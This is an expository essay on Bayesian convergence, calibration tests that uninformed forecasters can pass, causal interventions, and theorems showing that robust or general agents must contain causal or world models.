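Most sequences have no pattern, so a learner isn't at fault for failing to predict them. Failures on lawful sequences are harder to dismiss. For any program that makes predictions, another program can run it and print the opposite digit each time. The resulting sequence is lawful, but the first program gets every digit wrong. Solomonoff's prior escapes this only because no program can calculate its forecasts. Belot shows that even among computable sequences, those that any given computable method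 predicts successfully form a negligible set, in the sense of a version of "meagre" adapted to programs.

More encouraging is the theorem by Noguchi that one prior can cover a set of laws exactly when a countable list of conditioning rules approximates them all. Both halves of the proof are informative:

- *No prior covers more than this.* Take any prior, and for each n group together the histories after which its forecasts differ by at most 1/n. This gives a countable list of rules. If the prior weakly merges with some law, the law's probabilities end up close to the prior's forecasts, so the same rules approximate the law too.
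- *Some prior covers all of it.* For any countable list of rules, Noguchi builds a prior whose forecasts come from observed frequencies within the classes, such as the share of 1s among the digits that followed "1, 0".

A set of this kind, such as the Markov laws, may be a meagre part of what is logically possible, but it includes many of the laws scientists use. The theorem doesn't help determine whether the actual process belongs to the set, which is an empirical question.

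### A million 1s

A long enough record of accurate forecasts might seem to show that the learner's prior was good.

Suppose a learner assigns probability 1/2 to "always 1" and 1/2 to "1 up to period 1,000,000, then 0", and that one of these laws is true. Over the first 999,000 periods, the learner predicts every digit correctly with probability 1, so no forecaster could have a better record. But the data have probability 1 under both laws, so the learner's posterior probability for "always 1" is still 1/2.

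The learner is also certain and right about the next 1,000 digits, but it knows no more about the digit after those than it did at the start.

With a prior weight of 1/2, the learner's total error cannot exceed 0.69 nats, and so far it is zero. In period 1,000,001 the learner will give the correct digit a probability of 1/2, which adds the full 0.69 nats, and it will make no errors after that.

Other learners would have the same perfect record. One who initially gave "always 1" a probability of only 0.1% would assign a 99.9% probability to a 0 in period 1,000,001, and one who never considered a switch would assign it zero probability. Someone who saw only their forecasts for the first million periods could not tell the three learners apart.

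Whether it is reasonable to put so much weight on one switching date depends on what one knows about the process. If nobody knows anything about it, the learner of the earlier table seems more sensible. That learner spread its doubt over all switching times, and after 999,000 1s it would give the next digit only about a one in a trillion chance of being a 0. For a machine whose counter overflows after a million cycles, the prior that favours one date is better, even though the run of 1s is the same.

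### When no candidate is true

This learner had the true law among its hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, consider learners who start without it and add new hypotheses as they think of them. They find that an existing proposal for doing this loses the guarantee that a learner will merge with the true hypothesis once it has been added, and they offer a version that keeps a form of the guarantee. Until the learner adds the true hypothesis, however, all its candidates are false.

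Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the posterior then concentrates on the candidates closest to the true law in relative entropy, the measure of forecasting error used above. His result holds for independent, repeated observations under fairly general conditions. With each observation, the log odds between two candidates change on average by the difference between their errors, and these changes add up.

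Suppose a coin gives a 1 with probability 0.65 and the learner considers only 0.5 and 0.8. Both are off by 0.15, but their relative entropies are about 0.046 and 0.061 nats per toss, because 0.8 gives each 0 a probability of only 0.2. If 6,500 of the first 10,000 tosses are 1s, the odds in favour of 0.5 are about 10⁶⁶ to 1. The learner is now practically certain of a false law, and its forecasts are still off by 0.15.

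Things can go worse if two candidates are equally close. Let the coin be fair and the candidates be 1/4 and 3/4. After s 1s in n tosses, equal priors give odds of

3^(2s − n)

in favour of 3/4. A lead of only five 1s over the 0s makes this 243 to 1, and a lead of five 0s makes it 1 to 243. Leads of any size occur in both directions if one waits long enough, so the learner swings forever between near certainty of one false law and near certainty of the other. It would have forecast perfectly by ignoring the data, since the average of the two candidates is exactly 1/2.

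The closest candidate can also be useless for short-range forecasting. A learner who considers only coins and watches the Markov chain from the earlier section will settle on a bias of 0.6. This matches the long-run frequency of 1s, but the true probability that the next digit is 1 is always either 0.9 or 0.15, depending on the previous digit.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that the posterior can even fail to settle on the closest candidate. They simulated an ordinary statistical task, fitting a curve to scattered points. Every candidate had equally large scatter everywhere, but the data did not. One fairly simple candidate was still a good approximation. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted from it to increasingly complicated curves that were worse approximations.

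The cause is the same as with the fair coin, where two bad candidates had a perfect average. A mixture of many bad curves gave the data a higher probability than the best single curve did, and Bayes's rule favors whatever gives the data a higher probability. By that measure the learner was predicting well, although nearly all its confidence was in bad hypotheses and its fitted curve was poor. Grünwald and van Ommen propose slowing the learning by raising each candidate's probability for the data to a power below 1, chosen from the data. In their simulations this largely fixed the problem.

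These cases limit what a pragmatist can claim. If the true law is not among a learner's candidates, the learner may become certain without becoming accurate, and it cannot tell from its certainty that its predictions are inaccurate.

### Incomplete models

One response is to accept incomplete models instead of requiring complete laws. An incomplete model describes only some features of the data and leaves the rest open. For example, "every even-numbered digit is a 0" allows the odd-numbered digits to follow any rule, or none. Formally, a complete law is a single probability measure, while an incomplete model is the set of all measures under which its statement holds.

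For any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecasting method that converges, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. The true law doesn't have to be on the list. If the odd-numbered digits follow a rule so complicated that no candidate describes it, the method will still learn to predict the even-numbered ones.

The proof uses an imaginary betting market, similar to Vovk's game between a sceptic and two forecasters. The market's prices serve as the forecasts. Each incomplete model has traders who bet when the prices stray too far from anything the model allows, choosing bets that are favourable under every measure in the model. If the model is true and the prices kept straying, these traders would expect to keep winning. One can set the prices so that none of these traders profits in this way, and the prices must then approach what any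 true model allows.

The result is weaker than strong merging in one respect, because its measure of distance gives little weight to the far future, but this doesn't matter to a pragmatist. More seriously, the method gives no guarantee about features that no model on the list describes, so someone still has to choose the list. But partial regularities are much easier to guess than complete laws, so it seems more plausible that a learner's list contains a few true ones.

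### Whether updating can do without a justified prior

Some Bayesians think they don't have to defend their choice of prior. Colin Howson argued in 2000 that induction resembles deduction, with the prior as the premises and the posterior as the conclusion, and that logic governs only the step between them. On this view, Bayes's rule solves the problem of induction even if the prior is no more than a prejudice.

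de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem*, argues that the step and the starting point can't be separated in this way. Bayes's rule tells learners to change their view of the world just enough to fit the new evidence and to keep everything else. That instruction makes sense only if the old view deserved to be kept. Someone who is certain for no reason that a coin is fair, and who then sees a thousand 1s, must by this rule go on giving the next toss an even chance. It's hard to see why they should.

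As de Canson points out, Howson needs a rule that determines what to believe after the evidence comes in. Howson's defenders could adopt a weaker reading of the rule, on which it only forbids having this prior, getting this evidence and not adopting the matching posterior. But a person can comply with that by giving up the prior, so the weaker rule alone doesn't determine what to believe.

The argument seems right about what Bayes's rule can justify by itself, and it explains why the convergence theorems don't end the dispute. The theorems assume a prior and derive what follows from it. According to de Canson, Bayesians can either look for a justification of priors, which coherence and Bayes's rule don't supply, or give up the idea that Bayes's rule is the logic of induction. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, chose the second option. He thought people should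 judge habits of inference by whether they produce mostly true beliefs, and should match their degrees of belief to observed frequencies.

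## Whether a forecaster can pass predictive tests without knowing the law

Ramsey's proposal to match beliefs to observed frequencies also suggests a way to judge forecasters without knowing their priors, by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's results for political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Such a comparison can identify forecasters who are badly wrong, but it is much less clear that someone who does well on it knows anything.

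### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast they use. The calibration score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, weighted by each forecast's share of the days. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose the data alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and three people forecast the chance of a 1. The table also gives each person's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

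| Forecasts | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%, … | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 90%, 10%, 90%, … | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| always 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The person who always says 50% gets a perfect calibration score without having noticed anything about the data, while the person who says 10% and 90% has clearly spotted the pattern but scores slightly worse. The Brier score ranks them more sensibly because, as Foster and Hart (2023) explain, it is the calibration score plus a penalty for giving the same forecast on days that turn out differently. But a judge who doesn't know how predictable the process is can't tell what counts as a good Brier score, since even the best forecaster of a fair coin can't expect to do better than 0.25.

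The judge could instead check odd and even periods separately. In odd periods the outcome is always 0, so a forecast of 50% is badly off. But if the data run 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, half of the odd periods and half of the even periods contain a 1, so the constant forecast passes this test. The judge can expose it by checking the periods that follow two 0s, which always contain a 1. An instruction that selects periods using only what happened before them is called a checking rule.

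### Passing without knowledge

An opponent can keep the calibration score of a forecaster who doesn't randomise at 1/4 or more by always producing the digit the forecaster considers less likely. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence without knowing what produces it. This holds even if the opponent knows the forecaster's method and every past forecast, as long as the opponent doesn't know the result of the current random choice.

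Their later survey gives a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature:

1. *Set up the game.* Fix the number of periods. Nature picks a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the forecaster picks a rule for choosing forecasts from a finite grid, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score.
2. *Let Nature go first.* Suppose Nature announces the probabilities with which it will choose each sequence. The forecaster can then work out the chance that the next digit is a 1 and round it to the nearest point on the grid.
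3. *Bound the loss.* Over a long record, the frequency of 1s after each forecast will probably be close to that forecast, apart from rounding. The expected loss is therefore small.
4. *Reverse the order.* By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference who goes first in a finite game of pure conflict, provided that both players may randomise. So the forecaster has a single random strategy that keeps the expected loss just as small against every sequence.

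The proof shows that such a strategy exists without specifying it. In *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart describe the basic idea as choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve.

For example, suppose it has rained on 50 of the 100 days for which the forecast was 40%, which is ten too many, and on 40 of the 100 days for which it was 50%, which is ten too few. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, either the error in the 40% record grows by 0.6 of a day or the error in the 50% record shrinks by 0.5. If it stays dry, either the error in the 40% record shrinks by 0.4 or the error in the 50% record grows by 0.5. In both cases the total error grows by only 0.05 of a day on average, and it would grow by only 0.005 if the possible forecasts were one percentage point apart instead of ten.

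The forecaster can always find such a pair. A forecast of 0% can't have too little rain on its record, and a forecast of 100% can't have too much. Somewhere on the way up, either a forecast has exactly the right record, or one with too much rain sits next to one with too little. (If the two errors differ in size, the coin has to favour the forecast with the smaller error.)

Nothing in this procedure concerns clouds or air pressure. The forecaster is only keeping accounts.

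### Harder tests

Even with more checking rules, a forecaster can pass without knowing the law. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, showed that a forecaster can pass any countable list of checking rules on every sequence. The forecaster tracks a running error for each rule and picks each forecast to push the errors, taken together, back towards zero whichever outcome occurs. This doesn't require randomising, because these rules don't depend on the current forecast. Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, cover rules that do, such as "even periods in which the forecast is between 60% and 70%". For those rules, the forecaster has to randomise again.

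*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the result beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a finite number of periods, and anyone who forecasts with the true probabilities will pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the true law is. Then someone who knows nothing about the law can also pass with a probability of at least 95% on every possible sequence.

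The proof again supposes that Nature moves first. If Nature announces a law, the forecaster can repeat it and probably pass, because the test has to be fair to honest experts. Nature gains nothing by choosing among several laws at random, because a lottery over laws is itself a law, which the forecaster can announce. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a strategy that will probably pass even if it moves first, without knowing Nature's law. Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this. The forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests, which honest experts would probably pass too, so the same proof applies.

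*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a simpler kind of manipulation. Suppose a judge accepts a forecaster if their theory gave the actual data a higher probability than a benchmark did. The benchmark is a fair coin and the data are ten binary digits, so the benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible strings a probability of 1/1024. The forecaster picks one string at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1023. This theory beats the benchmark unless the data match the excluded string, so the forecaster passes with probability 1023/1024. The judge could require a wider margin, but would then reject an honest expert who reported that the coin was very slightly biased.

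Sandroni's theorem does not cover every test. Foster and Vohra describe one by Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni that can reject a forecaster after finitely many periods but never finally accepts one. No ignorant forecaster can be confident of passing it on all data. But the judge may have to wait an extremely long time before rejecting anyone, and needs the forecaster's entire theory, including forecasts for histories that never occurred. If the judge looks only at the forecasts actually made, ignorant forecasters can pass again. Shmaya proved this in 2008 for every Borel test, a class that includes practically any test someone could write down.

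Another way to make a test hard to pass without knowing the law is to require difficult computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test in which the digits encode a number followed by its factors, and a forecaster fails if they did not expect the correct factors. The judge can check the factors quickly, but a forecaster who doesn't know the law would need an efficient way to find them, and nobody has published one. Ignorant forecasters can therefore pass in principle, but the calculations may be far beyond them.

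### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Pomatto and colleagues connect these results to the convergence theorems. In their model, Bob claims to be an expert and announces a probability measure over all sequences, and Alice decides which finite histories would discredit it. If Bob is honest, Alice only has to pick an event to which he gives a very low probability and reject him if it happens. Her task is harder when Bob may know nothing and may choose his measure in order to pass.

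They prove that if Bob may then announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, he can manipulate every test that an honest expert would expect to pass. But if his opinion must have the Blackwell–Dubins property, Alice has a test that he can't manipulate. An opinion has this property if it would strongly merge with any law that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. So strategic forecasters can be caught only in a framework where data would also bring Bayesian learners with compatible opinions to agree.

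Her test can be surprisingly crude. Suppose she rejects Bob if the data begin with so many 1s that his opinion gave that beginning a probability below 1%. If he announced a fair coin, he fails after seven 1s, and if he announced a coin that gives a 1 90% of the time, he fails after 44. He may pick his opinion at random from a list, but a long enough run of 1s will discredit everything on it. (Savage's axioms prevent him from giving "always 1" itself a positive probability.)

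Without the Blackwell–Dubins property, Bob could announce that the 1s will certainly stop but, like the lottery learner, give each particular stopping time probability 0. He would then give every finite run of 1s probability 1, so no such run could count against him. He would fail on other data, but the minimax argument shows that some lottery over opinions will probably pass whatever the data are.

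The positive half of this result is weaker than it seems. A test counts as non-manipulable if, for each of Bob's strategies, there is at least one finite history on which he would fail. Alice's crude test meets this definition, but Bob would pass it on almost any data that didn't begin with a run of 1s.

Judges can test forecasters better if they know more about the process behind the data. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) use the class of laws that Jackson and colleagues identified, under which a learner can eventually find out everything important for prediction. An expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. In the version announced at the Technion (2007), the expert can learn from the data until that date, and the judge then compares the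 expert's forecasts with the observed frequencies.

An expert who knows the law also knows how long the learning will take. An ignorant forecaster has to guess, and the data may be all 1s until long after the date they name, then turn to 0s. The test works only because the judge excludes theories on which the learning never ends. Even then, an ignorant forecaster can sometimes pass. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about a coin but watches 10,000 tosses will probably predict the later frequencies well enough.

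Pomatto's later paper gives an exact condition for when this kind of screening is possible. The judge first fixes a set of laws from which forecasters must choose. The condition concerns Bayesians who believe the true law is in this set or is a limit of laws in it. The judge can screen out ignorant forecasters as reliably as desired if and only if some such Bayesian would make forecasts as far as one likes from those of every law in the set, measured over all events. The judge can then use this imaginary Bayesian as the benchmark and accept a forecaster whose law gave the data a higher probability than the Bayesian did.

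Coins of unknown bias meet the condition. Each forecaster must name a bias, and the imaginary Bayesian uses Laplace's rule. Suppose 6,500 of 10,000 tosses come up heads. This record is about 84 times as probable under a bias of 0.65 as under Laplace's rule. But a forecaster who named a bias more than about 0.014 away from 0.65 does worse than the Bayesian and fails. Someone who picked a number between 0 and 1 at random would have about a 3% chance of passing. A forecaster couldn't have announced Laplace's rule, because it is not the law of any single coin.

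The expert's advantage comes from the small errors that Laplace's rule makes while it learns. This advantage grows slowly, to a factor of about 840 after a million tosses. By then the two forecasts for the next toss are almost identical, so a pragmatist would see no difference worth testing for. The judge can tell someone who knew the law from someone who only learned to forecast well, but must know in advance that the process is a coin. If it isn't, the judge will reject an expert who reports the true law.

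The set of all laws doesn't meet the condition, as expected from Sandroni's theorem. Neither does a set of laws that disagree only about the first outcome. A judge who learns enough to rule out some laws can also lose a good test, because a subset of a testable set is not always testable.

All these models compare someone who knows the true law with someone who knows nothing, but real experts are usually somewhere in between. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, consider an expert who knows only the best current opinion about which laws are likely. The judge pays this expert according to how well a theory performs. If the expert can also gather more information, testing can separate experts from others and pick out valuable theories. This seems closer to how testing works in science, where the prospect of a test gives people a reason to investigate.

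### What passing every check would show

Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, proved that a forecaster's probabilities converge to the true ones exactly when the forecaster passes a matching family of calibration tests on data from the true law. This convergence is called weak merging. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe a version for almost weak merging, which allows occasional errors.

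Suppose a forecaster repeatedly overestimates the probability of a 1 by at least 0.1. One checking rule marks exactly the periods when this happens. The frequency of 1s in those periods will follow the true probabilities, so it will stay at least 0.1 below the average forecast, and the forecaster will fail the test.

But the judge can't write this rule down without knowing the true probabilities. A judge who doesn't know the law has to work through a list of rules and hope the right one is on it, and by Lehrer's theorem a forecaster who doesn't know the law can pass every rule on the list. According to Foster and Vohra, calibration guarantees that the forecasts will eventually agree with past outcomes, while merging guarantees that they will eventually agree with future ones.

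A forecaster that passes a long enough list of checks, though, ends up forecasting nearly as the law does, even if it started out knowing nothing about the source of the data. Suppose the law is computable and the forecaster passes every check that a computer could carry out, including checks that sort periods by the current forecast. One such check marks the periods in which the law's probability of a 1 is close to 0.9 and the forecast is close to 0.5. If there were infinitely many such periods, about 90% of them would contain a 1, and the forecaster would fail the check. So these periods must eventually stop, and the same goes for any other large disagreement.

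At this stage, a forecaster who passes the tests without knowing the law is as useful as an expert, which is a point in the pragmatist's favour. In practice such a forecaster would struggle to pass, since Lehrer notes that no computable forecasting method could pass all these tests on every sequence.

### Jeffreys's law

Vovk credits the statistician Philip Dawid with the finding that the next-step forecasts of successful forecasters converge. Dawid named it "Jeffreys's law" in 1984, after a remark that Harold Jeffreys made in 1938. Jeffreys wrote that if a law has fitted a large body of data without systematic error, the probability of a further inference from it "approaches certainty whether the law is true or not". Dawid admitted to distorting Jeffreys's meaning somewhat.

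Calibration checks show why the forecasts must converge. If one forecaster says about 70% and the other says about 40% in the same infinitely many periods, the frequency of 1s in those periods can't match both forecasts, so at least one forecaster fails. The checks must use both sets of forecasts, because on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who is always right are both calibrated when judged separately, even though they never agree.

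*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2008) replaces the checks with bets by a sceptic like the one in the earlier betting game. In the strategy from Vovk's later proof, the sceptic bets as if the true probability were the geometric average of the two forecasts. With forecasts of 70% and 40%, one round changes the sceptic's capital as follows.

| Outcome | Capital against the 70% forecaster | Capital against the 40% forecaster | Product of the two |
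|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.79 | × 1.39 | × 1.10 |
| 0 | × 1.48 | × 0.74 | × 1.10 |

Whichever outcome occurs, the sceptic loses money against one forecaster but gains more than enough against the other to make up for it, so the product of the two stakes rises by 10%. After 100 such rounds the product has grown about 14,000-fold, which means the sceptic has multiplied the stake against at least one forecaster by 117 or more.

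Vovk reads the result as a link between two theories of truth. On the correspondence theory, true beliefs agree with reality, and on the convergence theory, truth is where opinions meet. Two forecasters who agree with reality, in the sense that nobody can get rich by betting against either of them, will agree with each other. But two forecasters can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Comparing forecasters is most useful when at least one of them knows the law. Foster and Vohra report that a simple test by Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein can then pick out the informed one. If none of the forecasters knows the law, they can pass a comparative test independently of each other.

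Two learners can agree forever about the next step and still disagree about the law. On a run of 1s, the lottery learner and someone certain of "always 1" make identical forecasts, so no calibration test could tell them apart. Dawid might not have seen this as a problem. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), he had already argued that a forecast is rarely an estimate of an underlying "objective" probability and is better treated as an estimate of whether the event will happen.

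Two forecasters may also agree because the data never include the cases on which they differ. Suppose one holds that the digit is 1 on even days and 0 on odd days, and the other holds that each digit is the opposite of the one before. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … both forecast correctly every day. If the first two digits were 0, 0, the first forecaster would expect a 0 on day three and the second a 1. But two 0s in a row never occur, so a judge who only watches cannot tell which of them understands the process. Someone who could force the second digit to be 0 could find out from the third digit.

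## What success under changed conditions shows

Forcing a digit to be 0 is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. The convergence theorems are about processes that nobody disturbs. Even exact knowledge of such a process may not be enough to predict what a disturbance would do, as the example of the lamp with two possible wirings showed.

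### Three worlds with the same data

Suppose each period produces two digits at the same time, X and Y, independently of earlier periods. In one world, X is a fair coin and Y copies it 90% of the time. In another, Y is the fair coin and X does the copying. Both worlds give the pair the same probabilities:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

These four numbers fix the probability of every sequence of pairs, so the two worlds have the same data-generating law in the formal sense. A learner who knows this law forecasts as well as anyone could in either world. Observing more pairs never helps the learner tell which world it is in, whereas laws that differ only in the distant future would eventually produce different data.

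Now someone sets X to 1, which causation researchers write as do(X = 1). In the first world Y copies X, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9. In the second world Y comes from its own coin and doesn't respond to X, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5. In a third world, X and Y each copy a hidden fair coin about 94.7% of the time. This gives the same table of pairs, but setting either digit has no effect on the other.

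| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of X = 1 after setting Y to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Suppose X records whether patients take a medicine and Y records whether they recover. A doctor would want to know whether the data come from the first world, where the medicine works, or the second, where patients who are recovering anyway are the ones who take it.

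A Bayesian learner that starts by giving the first two worlds equal probability will still give them equal probability after seeing a million pairs. If someone then sets X to 1, the learner gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.7, which is wrong in both worlds. But it would learn quickly from further interventions. If Y causes X, about 14 more would typically bring the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right answer.

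### How a shift breaks the guarantees

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires that a single law generate all the data, past and future, and that this law be absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's. A change in conditions can violate this requirement. Suppose a learner is certain of the table of pairs, and from some period on someone always sets X to 1. The law that generates the data, including the intervention, now gives probability 1 to an endless run of X = 1, while the learner gives it probability 0. Absolute continuity fails, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. If Y causes X, the learner will keep giving Y = 1 a probability of 0.9, although Y is 0 half the time.

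A learner would recover from this change if its prior gave some weight to a law that includes the change, because the theorem would then cover that law. But its accurate record from before the change would not have helped, as with "green" and "grue". The recovery depends on what the prior contained about such changes and their effects.

A designer can deliberately give an agent a prior of this kind. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents each shift as an intervention on a causal model, and the agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and which version of the environment it is in. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting without observing the full state.) Such an agent can plan in an unfamiliar version, but someone has to supply the causal model first.

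### Agents that adapt to many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent has learned causes if it succeeds after enough different disturbances. Success under these conditions can therefore reveal causal knowledge even if accurate forecasts of undisturbed data can't.

Their environment consists of finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and some influence others. An agent sees some of the variables, or none, and makes one decision, which earns a payoff. Its regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The shifts are local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or change its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as swapping 0 and 1. They also include random mixtures of these. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

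- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. This is true of most forecasting and classification, but not of a robot that moves things around.
- No single policy is best under every distribution of the variables. Otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about them.
- The variables include every common cause, so the hidden coin in the third world would have to be one of them.
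- An observer knows the payoffs and sees how the agent decides after each shift.

The agent may also know which shift has taken place. An agent that had to detect the shift itself would have a harder task, so it would need at least the same knowledge.

Under these assumptions, if the agent decides optimally after every such shift, its decisions determine the causal model of all the variables that influence the payoff, including those the agent never sees. The model specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, which occupy zero volume in the space of possible environments. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the weakest causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make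 low-regret decisions.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must guess Y without seeing either digit. A correct guess of 1 pays 2, a correct guess of 0 pays 1, and a wrong guess pays nothing, so guessing 1 pays more on average whenever the probability that Y = 1 is above 1/3.

1. *Set X to 1.* The agent guesses 1 whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because 0.9 and 0.5 are both above 1/3. This decision alone doesn't distinguish the two worlds.
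2. *Set Y to 0.* The agent guesses 0.
3. *Mix the two.* With probability q set X to 1, and otherwise set Y to 0. The probability of Y = 1 is now q times its probability under do(X = 1).
4. *Raise q from 0 to 1.* The guess flips from 0 to 1 when this product passes 1/3. That happens at q = 0.37 if X causes Y and at q = 0.67 if Y causes X.

An observer who knows the payoffs can therefore work out the effect of X on Y from the agent's guesses alone. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might flip a little early or late, but the flip would still fall between 0.33 and 0.41 in one world and between 0.60 and 0.73 in the other. Only Y affects the payoff here, so the observer may not be able to tell from the guesses whether Y influences X. The general proof applies this method to one variable at a time, holding all the others fixed, and works backwards from the payoff.

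Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables and a simulated agent that chose between two decisions. The agent picked at random whenever the worse decision stayed within its permitted regret. Even when this regret was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions before the shift, the method found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Richens and Everitt suggest that if doctors can cure two diseases that they cannot observe directly, an observer could use the method to learn how the diseases affect each other from how a doctor's use of pain relief changes after each cure.

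The theorem also limits what anyone can learn from observation alone. An agent's decisions can't reflect information that is missing from both its training data and its built-in assumptions. An agent can't tell from the table of pairs which digit causes the other, so no amount of training on undisturbed pairs can guarantee that it will adapt to every shift, unless it starts with further assumptions about causes. Richens and Everitt note that even partial data from changed conditions can help. Suppose the chance of Y = 1 rises to 0.8 and the learner sees only X. The share of 1s in X rises to 0.74 if Y causes X, but stays at 0.5 if X causes Y.

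### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent can also show competence by pursuing many goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what such an agent must have learned. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators.

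The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and doesn't randomise. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

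Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 this gives:

| Depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

The bounds for depth 2 are useless, because a guess of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the truth. But at depth 5,001, even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible one would reveal P to within about 0.03.

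The proof again looks for a flip. Suppose that pulling a lever in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.3.

1. Offer the agent two alternative goals. Both require it to go to the room and pull the lever ten times. It achieves one goal if the door opens at most k times, and the other if the door opens more than k times.
2. Make the agent commit itself with its first action, for instance by stepping left for "at most k" and right for "more than k".
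3. The agent can't influence the door, so the best it can do is to choose the likelier goal. For k = 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance. For k = 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance.
4. Raise k from 0 to 10 and watch the first action. It changes at k = 3, so the observer estimates P at about 3/10.

A goal with ten pulls has depth 21. With more pulls, the flip point determines P more precisely. A suboptimal agent may choose the less likely goal when the two chances are close, which is why δ appears in the bound. For each transition, n such choices are enough, so the observer doesn't have to test every possible goal.

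This method can be inaccurate for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the bound at depth 5,001 is about 0.0007, or two thirds of P. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can be highly competent at long tasks and still be badly wrong about how often a rare accident happens.

The result also leaves open the kind of causal question that opened this section. If X and Y are parts of the same state, the transition probabilities give the chance of each pair of values after each action, but they almost never show which digit influences the other. An agent could therefore pursue every goal optimally without knowing how the environment would respond if someone set X from outside. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

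They tried a simplified version of the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and the researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Greatest depth of the test goals | Agents with 500 steps of experience | Agents with 10,000 steps |
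|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Testing the agents on goals deeper than 50 hardly improved the estimates. The remaining errors were probably the agents' own mistakes about the environment, which no test could remove.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it might seem, because its agents already contained explicit world models. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment showed that an observer can recover such a model from the agent's choices alone. It did not test the more interesting case of agents built without a model.

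### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound gives no information at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could either. They consider an agent that chooses optimally whenever the goal is to reach one of a set of states on the next step. The agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

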